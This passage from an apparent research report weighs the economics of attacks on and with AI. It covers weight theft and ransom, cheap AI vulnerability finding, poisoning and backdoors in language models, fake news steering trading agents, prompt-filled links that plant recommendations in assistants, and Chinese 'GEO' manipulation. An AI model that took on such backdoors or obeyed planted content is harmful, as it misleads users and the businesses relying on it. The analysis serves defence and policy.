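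If US officials are right, defences against distillation could make stolen weights more valuable. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, which would reduce what the copiers gain from each query. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that models built by distillation may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios. Free models would then fall further behind, and anyone holding a stolen leading model would keep their advantage for longer.

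### Ransom

A thief who can't find a buyer might try to sell the model back to its owner. The most a victim should rationally pay is

maximum ransom = L × (u − v)

L is the loss if the criminal carries out the threat, u is the chance that the criminal does so if the victim refuses to pay, and v is the chance that the criminal does so even if the victim pays.

By this formula, ordinary ransomware can justify a ransom close to the victim's full loss. Suppose a company will lose $10 million in business unless it recovers its encrypted files, and paying for the key is its only way to recover them. If the key has a 90% chance of working, the company should pay up to $9 million. Now suppose a gang threatens to publish a model's weights, which would cost the developer $100 million. The developer estimates a 50% chance of publication if it refuses to pay, since the gang may be bluffing or may prefer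 a private sale, and a 40% chance if it pays, since the gang keeps its copy. The developer should pay at most $10 million, only slightly more than the company, although its possible loss is ten times as large.

These numbers are invented, but Clop's victims grew less willing to pay for much the same reason. The loss also shrinks with every month that free models improve, so a developer gains by dragging out the negotiation. Besides lost sales, though, a developer might fear that anyone could use the published model for hacking without supervision, and that customers and governments would blame the company. Those risks raise L, but they would also bring the gang far more attention from police and intelligence services than it would get for attacking a mid-sized manufacturer.

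Threats to delete a model are weaker still, because a developer that serves millions of people keeps copies of the weights on many servers. A small company with only one copy of a customised model is more vulnerable, and criminals have long made money from owners like that. In a 2020 case that RAND cites, a hacker held about 23,000 MongoDB databases to ransom and threatened to report their owners to European privacy regulators.

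A gang would do better to stop the developer from working. If 10,000 rented chips at $3 an hour sit idle during an attack, the developer loses $720,000 a day and its next model is delayed. The gang could do this with ordinary ransomware, without knowing anything about AI.

Customers' conversations may give criminals the most leverage of anything an AI company stores. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Those secrets stay sensitive long after the model is out of date, and the availability of free models doesn't make them less valuable. A hacker who stole patients' notes from the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo first demanded money from the company and then, in 2020, emailed patients to demand about €200 each. A thief with a chatbot's records could likewise threaten the company and its users, but would first have to find the people with something to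 hide and enough money to pay.

The MongoDB case involved ordinary databases and the Vastaamo case involved therapy notes, so they are only a rough guide to how threats against an AI developer might go. A developer that paid quietly would leave no public record, which makes it hard to judge how often criminals have made such threats.

### Would criminals steal to order?

A buyer who commissions a theft saves the thief from having to find one, which is the thief's biggest problem. If a state offered $20 million for a model's weights, a syndicate that spent $1 million on the attempt would break even with a 5% chance of success. At 10%, it would make an average profit of $1 million, before accounting for the risk of arrest. But it would have to trust the buyer to pay after delivery, and would have no recourse if the buyer refused. The same ten professionals could spend those months on ransomware,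 where they already know how to collect the money. Akira took more than $73 million that way in 2025.

A state has little reason to outsource the whole job. RAND notes that states keep reusable tools and access, so each further operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. Some goals don't require stolen weights. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that those researchers have trained defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

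States and rivals are more likely to pay criminals for parts of an attack. RAND describes how a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to get into a building, at almost no risk to itself. Access brokers already sell logins to strangers without asking how they will be used. A broker with a stolen login to an AI company could sell it the same way for a few thousand dollars and never learn that the buyer wanted the model's weights.

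## Has AI made ordinary software cheaper to attack?

A criminal can spend a month trying to fool, poison or copy an AI model, or spend it attacking ordinary software. If ordinary attacks get cheaper, attacks on models have to pay more to be worth choosing. AI has made ordinary attacks cheaper, and British officials have seen more attackers taking advantage of this since September 2026. But AI has cut some of the attackers' costs far more than others, and software makers are using it too.

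### Small programs and private secrets

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues argued that language models would let criminals profit from little-used software and the private contents of each victim's computer, both of which they had mostly neglected.

If finding a flaw costs even $1,000, an attacker has to reach at least several thousand users to expect any profit. A model that finds the flaw for a few dollars lowers F, the fixed cost, so much that a program with a few hundred users may be worth attacking. Such programs are often easy targets because criminals and honest researchers have had little reason to examine them.

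Having people search every victim's files costs too much, but a model can go through the messages and photographs and pick out whatever the owner would pay most to keep private. That could raise g, the gain per success, for a small increase in the cost per target. The model can also make mistakes, but if 10% of attempted exploits fail because it reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminal loses only about 10% of the income.

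To test the idea about small programs, Carlini and colleagues gave a model the code of 200 add-ons for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Running the model cost $270. It reported flaws in 54 add-ons, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them, three of which were serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, or about nine cents per user if an add-on has 1,000 users. This figure excludes the work of checking all 54 reports by hand, and the researchers thought the attack would probably lose money at 2025 prices. They warned the developers, but only one replied and fixed the flaw, so an exploit for obscure software may keep working for a long time.

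### Searching half a million emails

The researchers also searched about 500,000 emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed American energy company. They compared a standard tool for finding sensitive data with cheap language models.

| | Standard tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | $1.50 | $60 to $100 |
| Passwords found | just over 300 | over 600 |
| Share of results that were correct | just under 70% | over 95% |

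The model was worth its extra cost if a password was worth more than about $0.40, or a credit card number more than $4.48. Those figures assume that weeding out false results costs nothing. If a person has to be paid to do it, the model compares more favorably because it makes fewer mistakes. The model also worked better in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the standard tool found only 21 passwords, while the model's total stayed within 6% of its English total.

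The emails are more than 20 years old, and people rarely send passwords by email now. A criminal who runs an infostealer already gets saved passwords without reading anybody's mail. So the $0.40 figure is more useful for comparing the two tools than for estimating what a modern thief would earn.

Models can also find secrets that standard tools don't look for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague. Processing every mailbox with that model would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per mailbox, so a blackmailer would break even if 1 mailbox in 50 led to a payment of $1,000. Searching at random is much less promising. The researchers ran a model over a million pictures from the web, at about one cent each, and found 12 with real financial information, a cost of more than $800 for each one found.

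Tailoring a blackmail threat to the victim increases what they stand to lose, but the blackmailer still has the same problem as Clop, because the victim can't be sure that paying will keep the secret private.

The paper's description of models as worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws is now out of date. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test it had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The paper's economic argument works with cheap, mediocre models, and with better ones it applies to well-defended software too.

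### Ransomware for 70 cents

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype in which a model carries out the attack on a victim's machine. The model looks through the files, decides which matter, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a personalized ransom note. A complete run would cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices.

The team tested two free models on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller. The larger model found 69% of the sensitive files and carried out its chosen action on 96% of the files it picked. The smaller one found 63% and wrote its encryption to the intended standard in only one of eight runs. Most of its errors were repairable, but some could have made the files impossible to recover, leaving a gang with less to offer victims in return for a ransom.

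Raz and colleagues expect automation to make smaller victims profitable. Their model cost of $0.70 per victim leaves out getting into the network, spreading through it, negotiating and collecting the money. Suppose a gang buys access to each network at the average price of $439 and 1 victim in 20 pays. Each ransom then has to be about $8,800 to cover access and the model for all 20 victims, and only $14 of that is for the model. The saving in labour may be large, but the gang won't pursue very small victims unless access gets cheaper too.

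### Software that holds money

A *smart contract* is a program on a cryptocurrency ledger that holds money and moves it automatically. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), thefts from these programs are often instant and irreversible. The thief therefore doesn't need a buyer or a negotiator. In November 2025, someone used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading service, according to Anthropic.

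Researchers can replay such thefts on a private copy of the ledger and add up the simulated takings. In one 2025 project, models produced exploits worth $4.6 million against contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, according to a summary Schneier quotes in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million across 200 cases. DeepSeek V4 took $44.7 million at a cost of $0.37 per case, or $74 in total. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 per case and scored 20.2%, while DeepSeek scored 36.6%.

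Those contracts all had flaws worth exploiting, so the models did not have to look for vulnerable ones. A search of 2,849 new contracts gives a better idea of what a thief could earn. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that the agents found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5's exploits brought in a simulated $3,694 for about $3,476 in model costs, a profit of about $109 per flaw.

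That is a poor return, but the cost of searching should fall faster than the amount stolen. If each contract had cost $0.37 to search and the thief had still found both flaws, the profit would have been about $2,640. But anyone can run the same search, and only the first thief to exploit a flawed contract gets the money.

### What a zero-day exploit costs

In 2024 the exploit buyer Crowdfense publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a zero-day exploit against the iPhone. Its top offers were $5 million for Android phones, $3.5 million for Apple's Safari browser and $3 million for Google's Chrome. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) compares these prices with what AI companies have spent on finding flaws. The offers came from one buyer, before models could find flaws in bulk, so they are a baseline and today's prices may be quite different.

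Anthropic reported that a thousand runs of its Mythos Preview model cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Turning a flaw into an exploit that a broker would pay millions for takes much more work than finding it. In another experiment, several hundred attempts to write exploits for the Firefox browser cost about $4,000 and produced two that worked. Both were crude, and they worked only because the researchers had switched off some of Firefox's protections. Buyers who pay Crowdfense's prices want exclusive exploits that work reliably and secretly against fully protected devices.

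These experiments date from early 2026, and models have improved since. But even a large fall in the price of zero-days might not change much for ordinary criminals, who seldom need them. Pesoli and colleagues point out that someone who wants to get into a company can buy a stolen password, deceive an employee or bribe an insider. A shortage of exploits did not hold most criminals back either. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's count of more than 14,000 exploits for flaws published in 2025, but by the end of that year only about 1% of the year's flaws were confirmed to have been used in attacks.

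### What attackers did in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had used software designed for testing a company's defences to direct AI agents, which quickly searched all of a victim's internet-facing systems and tried to exploit what they found. Some victims suffered outages and others lost control of systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

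The NCSC considered none of the weaknesses new and thought the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. This fits the model of Allodi and colleagues, in which attackers stop relying on one old exploit and try everything once new ones cost nothing.

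Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that older free models such as DeepSeek's worked well enough for the attackers, who could simply start again if the model refused. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

This could reduce the cost of access, which the 70-cent figure for ransomware left out. Suppose each break-in attempt costs a gang $5 and 1 in 20 works. Access then costs an average of $100 per victim instead of $439. If 1 victim in 20 pays, the ransom needed to cover access and the model drops from about $8,800 to about $2,000.

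It is less clear how much total crime has increased. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. The NCSC's later statement doesn't necessarily contradict this, because some agents may have replaced people who would have attacked anyway, and victims may have reported late. In December, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported that some security companies could not keep up with demand, though others disagreed.

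There is also little sign yet of the most novel prediction by Carlini and colleagues, extortion tailored to each victim's secrets. Analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly write new malware for each victim, which makes the attackers harder to identify. This kind of tailoring does not raise the ransom. Happe (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, found that earlier abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also showed criminals using models to speed up familiar work.

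### Cheaper repairs

Software makers can run the same searches as attackers, and they also have the full code, the test systems and the authority to change the program. Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 of the bugs it dealt with in one version of its Firefox browser. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month that autumn.

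An attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, but a defender has to check each reported flaw and fix the real ones. In an earlier project with Firefox, a model submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were real vulnerabilities. Checking them all would cost $5,600 to $56,000 if an expert earning $100 to $250 an hour spent half an hour to two hours on each. The developers would then have to write, test and release the fixes.

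Users also have to install the fixes, which already took a median of 43 days in Verizon's data, before AI increased the number of patches. Hurrying is risky too. Johnson reports that widespread patching of AI-discovered flaws seems to have contributed to outages. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects attackers to benefit more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, so they can let it experiment in ways that a hospital can't allow on its own network.

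Popular software should benefit most from cheaper repairs, because one fix protects everyone who installs it and the maker can afford to produce it. But many open-source projects depend on unpaid volunteers, who must now deal with far more reports. Pesoli and colleagues suggest that companies relying on such software should pay for the checking and send finished fixes. The developers of the small browser add-ons, most of whom never answered a warning, are unlikely to get such help.

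### How many layers stop a million attempts?

Patching every flaw may be unnecessary if an intruder has to get past several defences. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out how many a defender needs. Let f be the chance that one defence fails to stop an attempt, n the number of defences and N the number of attempts. If every defence and every attempt is independent, then

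chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − fⁿ)^N

Ten fairly weak defences, each failing 43% of the time, keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts, and 25 are enough to do so against a million. For each defence added, the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts to keep the same chance of success.

The same relationship applies to cost. Suppose a company has three such defences and each attempt costs $100. An attacker will need about 13 attempts per breach, so a breach costs roughly $1,260. If AI lowers the cost of an attempt to $1, a breach costs about $13. Adding six more defences of the same quality would raise the cost of a breach to nearly $2,000, more than offsetting the hundredfold fall in the cost of an attempt.

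Real attackers learn from failure, so Lohn also considers attackers who can always get past a defence once they have beaten it. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to beat. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that anyone gets through all 15 unnoticed is below 5%. If the defender notices 10% of attempts, the chance drops to about 1 in 100 million.

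The result is just as sensitive to a fall in the detection rate. By the same formula, if attackers become stealthy enough to halve the rate to 2.5%, at least one breach is almost certain. The NCSC says that today's agents are easy to detect, but future tools might not be.

Lohn calls the models simplifications. The assumption most likely to fail is that the layers of defence are independent, since one stolen administrator password may open several at once. A program exposed directly to the internet may also have only one or two defences. The NCSC thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, which suggests that many victims had few working layers. Cheaper attacks are a more immediate problem for them than the formula implies.

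### The effect on AI-specific attacks

When ordinary attacks get cheaper, criminals give up more by spending their money on anything else. The gang in the bookkeeping example could turn $20,000 into $60,000 with other attacks, so a successful poisoning had to bring in $1.2 million to match that. If AI halved the cost of those other attacks and the gang could find twice as many victims, the same $20,000 would bring in $120,000. A successful poisoning would then have to bring in $2.4 million, unless AI also made poisoning more likely to work.

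Competition may reduce this advantage. Ransomware gangs were already earning less per attack in 2025, and more criminals will pursue the same victims now that anyone can run hacking agents. Prompt injection also loses less of its appeal than poisoning does, because it already took little effort to try. It earns little mainly because few agents can spend much money without asking for approval, and easier hacking does not change that.

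However, stealing AI access becomes more attractive. The NCSC says attackers run their agents on free models or buy access from illegal resellers, so every gang that adopts these agents is a possible customer for stolen keys. The software around AI models is also a natural target for the agents. Much of it is new, comes from small developers and has had little scrutiny, which is the kind of software Carlini and colleagues expected criminals to start attacking.

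## What would make poisoning and other laborious attacks worth the effort?

The gang in the bookkeeping example would spend $20,000 on a poisoning campaign with a 5% chance of success, and it could turn the same money into $60,000 through other crimes. To match that, a successful poisoning has to bring in $1.2 million. Three numbers determine this figure:

payout needed = cost × rival return ÷ chance of success

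The rival return is what the gang's best alternative brings in per dollar spent. The table shows the results of changing one number at a time, then all three together.

| Change | Cost | Rival return per dollar | Chance of success | Payout needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $3.00 | 5% | $1.2 million |
| Better chance | $20,000 | $3.00 | 25% | $240,000 |
| Lower cost | $2,000 | $3.00 | 5% | $120,000 |
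| Weaker rival | $20,000 | $1.50 | 5% | $600,000 |
| All three | $2,000 | $1.50 | 25% | $12,000 |

The changes multiply, so together they cut the payout needed to a hundredth of its original size. Real developments are affecting each of these numbers, as well as how much money a poisoned model could bring in.

### Models that approve loans and trades

Suppose a lender's model approves loans of $30,000 without human review, and a backdoor makes it accept any application that contains a certain phrase. The gang would need 40 loans to collect $1.2 million, but if its chance of success were 25%, it would need only eight, worth $240,000. Loans suit a thief because the lender pays at once and may not notice the fraud until borrowers miss their first repayments.

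But each application needs a believable identity, and a gang with 40 of those could also apply to lenders whose models nobody has poisoned. Poisoning is therefore worth only the extra loans it brings in. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN Amro needed only doctored photographs.

Trading raises a similar problem. Robinhood, an American broker, now lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts, and two other brokers have followed. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested what someone could do to such agents just by posting false news. They built a simple trading agent, gave it market data and news about 15 American stocks, and recorded about 10,000 decisions. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for prompt injection. Two false stories of about 30 words each changed it every time, on all 15 stocks.

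The agent responded more to a story's style than to its content. When the researchers removed the named source or the word "BREAKING" from a false report of a chief executive's arrest, the report's success rate fell from 100% to zero. They also inserted their strongest stories into the news as ordinary headlines, and these changed 46% to 72% of the decisions made by four models from three companies. All four models are older than today's best.

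A false good-news post costs less than a cent to write. In a simulation, each false story made a trading agent with $20,000 of buying power buy about $16,000 of stock. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that, in thinly traded shares, someone who traded ahead of these orders could make about $10 per agent. A profit of $1.2 million would therefore take 120,000 agents acting on the same post. The attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account, which investigators could trace.

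False news can move markets. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Anyone who could profit by misleading thousands of trading agents could do so with a fake post, without touching a model's training data. Putting models in charge of more money therefore also increases the reward for easier attacks.

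Criminals would use poisoning more only if defenders blocked the easier attacks and left the training data exposed. Defenders have made some progress in blocking those attacks. When Wang and Saxena had several analyst agents report to one trader, the attack's success rate fell to 9%, though it stayed at 74% when the agents debated one another.

### A few models behind many products

The bookkeeping gang's chance of success was so low partly because it didn't know which model its victims would end up using. If most bookkeeping assistants ran on the same two or three models, the gang would have to guess less. Its chances at the four steps, which were 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, might then be 90%, 70%, 80% and 50%, or about 25% overall instead of 5%.

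The second step, in which the backdoor survives filtering and later training, is the most doubtful of these improvements. Muhamed and colleagues' method raised attack success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best simpler ways of choosing poisoned examples, and it also worked on models that write code. But they rehearsed on their target, which a gang attacking a major developer could not do.

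Concentration does nothing for the last step, collecting the money and keeping it. One fix by the developer would still end the thefts everywhere.

Marketers already benefit from concentration. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies creating links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, which can tell the assistant to remember the company as a source to recommend. Its example links cover just five assistants: Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The company doesn't have to get anything into the training data. The effect can last, as with a poisoned model, but only for the person who clicked.

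Coding models offer the most plausible route to a large payout. If a gang got a popular one to write the same subtle flaw into thousands of programs, the gang could use that flaw to break into all of them. It would have to sell access to more than 2,700 networks, at the average price of $439 each, to make $1.2 million. It could make more by extorting the owners itself. Even Clop's Oracle campaign, which made the least of the four with confirmed payments, brought in $3 million.

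The gang would still have to find out which programs contained its flaw, and exploit it before reviewers or rival criminals found it. It could instead use the flaws that programmers leave by accident, which AI now finds cheaply. Clop could use its exploits immediately, but a gang that poisoned a coding model would have to wait for the model's release and then for programmers to use it.

### Could AI agents do the work?

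AI agents could write the poisoned documents, open accounts and run tests on a stand-in model. Better planning could also reduce the amount of poison needed. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and an attacker can corrupt that training by reversing some of the judgements. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how to calculate the fewest reversals that would have the same effect. In tests on artificial data, the method greatly reduced the number of reversals when there were many more examples than features describing them.

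However, planting the data accounted for only $1,000 of the gang's $20,000. Cutting the total to $2,000 would mean automating most of the rest, including moving the stolen money, and criminals seem to make little use of AI for that work. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides the activity of a fraud community on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages. Most of the discussion of AI concerned tools and skills. The stages of carrying out a fraud and extracting the money had 8 AI events out of more than 1,000, and AI first came up in those two stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release, respectively. Criminals don't post about everything they do, so the forum may understate their use of AI.

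AI would also make labour cheaper for other crimes, so it makes poisoning more attractive only if it cuts the cost of poisoning by a larger proportion than the cost of the alternatives. If AI cut the cost of poisoning to $2,000 but also made the rival attack ten times cheaper, each dollar spent on the rival would return $30. Poisoning would again need a payout of $1.2 million ($2,000 × 30 ÷ 0.05).

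Hughes and colleagues suggest another way AI could make skilled work cheaper for criminals. They found that AI had mainly helped existing low-profit schemes and people who were already skilled. They suggest its largest effect on cybercrime might come from layoffs and a weak job market, which could push capable developers into fraud. Some of these developers would know how companies train models, but a newly unemployed developer needs income soon, and ransomware pays sooner than poisoning.

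### Poisoning as a service

If ten customers split the cost of a $20,000 campaign, each would pay $2,000, as in the "lower cost" row of the table. Exploit kits made old flaws cheap to use in the same way. A similar business already exists for influencing what AI assistants recommend, most visibly in China.

In March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV asked an industry insider to promote a smartwatch that did not exist. He used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). GEO stands for *generative engine optimisation*, the practice of shaping online content so that AI models cite or recommend it. The program produced more than ten fake articles, and within days two AI models were ranking the watch highly, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

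Chinese media call this "poisoning", but it is probably not data poisoning in the strict sense. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reports that Lian Yunbo, of a Chinese government research institute, said people should separate problems that arise while a model is learning from those that arise when it gathers material for an answer. Developers are very unlikely to have retrained two models on ten new articles within days, so the models more likely found the articles through a web search.

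According to the same report, sellers choose which AI services to target, list the questions customers are likely to ask, and publish material that answers them in the client's favour. They ask the AI services those questions before and after publishing, and treat the job as done once the brand appears in the answers. Many clients are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns, and they pay the seller whether or not they profit.

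Some sellers now work for listed companies. Caixin Global reports that they charge about 50,000 yuan (about $7,300) a quarter to shape the answers investors get from AI models about a company's earnings. They promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the client's version, but that figure is a sales claim from an executive in the business. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate by the research firm iiMedia that the whole Chinese market for influencing AI answers, including honest work, grew 67% in 2025 to 34.9 billion yuan.

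These sellers could move into real poisoning fairly easily. They already publish false articles in bulk, and developers may later collect them for training. A few busy sellers could publish more than the 250 documents that were enough for the backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues. But the study does not show that 250 advertisements would change what a model recommends.

Selling backdoors to thieves would be harder. The seller could not show that a backdoor worked until the developer released the model, whereas a seller of fake reviews can show a client the result the same week. A thief who had paid in advance also could not go to court if the backdoor failed.

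### Where card thieves went when chips arrived

Better defences could also push criminals towards AI systems by making ordinary attacks less profitable. Lohn notes that defenders can slow intruders with account lockouts, limits on data transfers and human approval for risky actions. If such measures halved the return from ordinary attacks to $1.50, a successful poisoning would need to pay only $600,000.

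Payment cards offer a precedent. Thieves used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card and use it in stores. Chips are much harder to copy, but they don't protect purchases made online or by phone. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) traces what happened in several countries after they adopted EMV, the standard for chip cards.

In Britain, losses from counterfeit cards had dropped to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017. Total card fraud still rose from £365.2 million in 2010 to £566.0 million in 2017, when remote purchases accounted for £409.4 million. Spending grew faster than fraud, so losses per £100 spent fell slightly, from 7.4 pence to 7.0. In Australia, remote purchases made up 85% of card fraud by 2017. Thieves there also kept using copied cards at cash machines, which got chip readers later than shops did.

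In the United States, shops that had not adopted chip readers became liable for counterfeit fraud in October 2015. Between 2015 and 2016, losses on in-person card payments fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100, while losses on remote payments rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents.

The American shift looks weaker in figures for debit cards alone. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that remote fraud on the large card networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the change, but by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. One likely reason is that the old fraud still worked, since cards kept their magnetic stripes and shops often didn't ask for a PIN. Another is that American companies had already adopted tools against remote fraud.

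According to the Kansas City Fed, nearly 90% of in-person US debit payments used a chip by 2022. Yet its newer figures put in-person fraud on the large networks at 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023, compared with 1.0 cent in Australia. Defences that cover most of a system may not deter thieves if there is an easy way around them.

Thieves who did move to other crimes chose ones close to those they knew, using stolen card numbers online instead of on copied cards. British losses from online banking fraud also rose, from £51.2 million in 2011 to £121.4 million in 2017. In 2017, Britain began counting payments that customers themselves had made to fraudsters, which came to £236.0 million that year.

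By the same logic, a gang that could no longer exploit software flaws would probably try stolen passwords, then scam phone calls to the accounts department, long before it learned to poison a model. The gang compares poisoning with the best easier crime still available, so the rival return falls to $1.50 only if *every* easier crime returns $1.50 or less.

### What makes poisoning less profitable

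When developers filter training data, attackers have to make their poisoned examples hard to detect. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) finds that, in models that predict numbers, this makes each example weaker. The attacker therefore needs more of them, though the attack can still succeed.

If hiding the poison made planting it four times as expensive, the gang's total cost would rise only from $20,000 to $23,000, and the payout it needs would rise to $1.38 million. A filter that halved the backdoor's chance of survival would raise the payout needed much more, to $2.4 million. But Draganov and colleagues designed a poison that got past 11 defences, so such a filter may be hard to build.

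Companies that buy training data can also penalise dishonest sellers. *FedMark-FM* (2026), which designs a market for such data, gives a condition under which poisoning does not pay:

chance of a penalty × penalty + risk discount ≥ gain

The risk discount is what the market deducts from the payment to a seller who looks risky. If a poisoner stands to gain $10,000, the discount is $1,000 and audits catch 1 in 10 poisoners, the penalty has to be at least $90,000 to deter the attack. An anonymous seller would disappear rather than pay, so the market would need a deposit or a verified identity. The calculation covers only gains from the market itself, so deterring a gang that expects to steal $1.2 million through the finished model would take a much larger penalty.

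Frequent retraining limits how long a backdoor earns money. Suppose one brings in $100,000 a month. The gang would collect $1.2 million in a year, but only $300,000 if the developer replaced the model after three months with one trained on clean data. The attack would then need a 20% chance of success to match the gang's other crimes. But frequent retraining also shortens the wait for results, which is partly why spam filters were worth poisoning.

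Spending limits directly restrict the payout. If an AI agent can pay no more than $500 at a time without approval, a gang needs at least 2,400 successful thefts to collect $1.2 million, and each one gives somebody a chance to notice.

The law has so far done little to discourage companies that manipulate AI answers. Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small firm 50,000 yuan for inventing rankings in bulk to influence AI models, according to ITHome's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The fine equals what one client pays for a quarter of the investor service that Caixin Global describes. After two companies' AI tools wrote fake promotions, a court in Hangzhou ordered the companies to stop and to pay 100,000 yuan, according to OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). Beijing Youth Daily found in June that CCTV's exposé had not ended the trade and had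 made more people aware of it.

Lawyers disagree about whether new rules are needed. Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted by Caixin Global, says Chinese law leaves the offence, the liability and the penalties unsettled. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that existing law already forbids invented rankings and reviews, even if nobody proves that an AI model repeated them. They consider statements that are individually true but selective a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that these changed a model's answers, which vary from one attempt to the next. They recommend repeated tests over time and records of what the seller published.

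AI companies can act without waiting for the courts. Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. However, Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that research from Cornell Tech shows why the rules are hard to enforce at the source.

Liability may have more effect by changing how defenders behave. American shops had a reason to install chip readers once they had to pay for counterfeit fraud. Companies that run AI agents would have a similar reason to set spending limits if they had to cover their customers' losses.

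### What forecasters expect

Many forecasters expect AI-specific attacks to grow as companies adopt more AI. The credit-rating company Moody's predicted that model poisoning would "become more prevalent and pronounced" in 2026, according to Geller's *Moody's forecasts growing AI threats, regulatory friction for 2026*. The prediction is hard to check because Moody's gave no count of earlier cases.

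In BetaNews' *Cyber experts warn AI will accelerate attacks and overwhelm defenders in 2026*, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo made the more precise forecast that 2026 would bring the first publicly acknowledged major breach of a Fortune 500 company through prompt injection. American listed companies have to disclose serious breaches, so it should be easy to check whether he was right. The clearest theft by prompt injection so far, from Grok's cryptocurrency wallet, was far smaller than the breach he predicted.

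Researchers who study these attacks focus less on theft. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski's informal survey at a machine-learning conference, 12 people expected prompt injection to leak private data and three expected it to move money.

Company leaders and their security chiefs also have different priorities. FM magazine's *AI vulnerabilities emerge as fastest-growing cyber risk* describes a survey, published in January 2026, in which security chiefs were concentrating on ransomware, disrupted suppliers and software flaws, even though AI vulnerabilities topped the list of growing risks. Both views can be right, because a rare threat can grow quickly and still do little damage.

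Larger surveys don't settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked forecasters in May and June 2026 about financial losses from cybercrime, but those losses would rise just as much if criminals only got better at phishing. The experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered 24 risks and rated dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation the most severe, but those ratings are little evidence about thieves who attack models.

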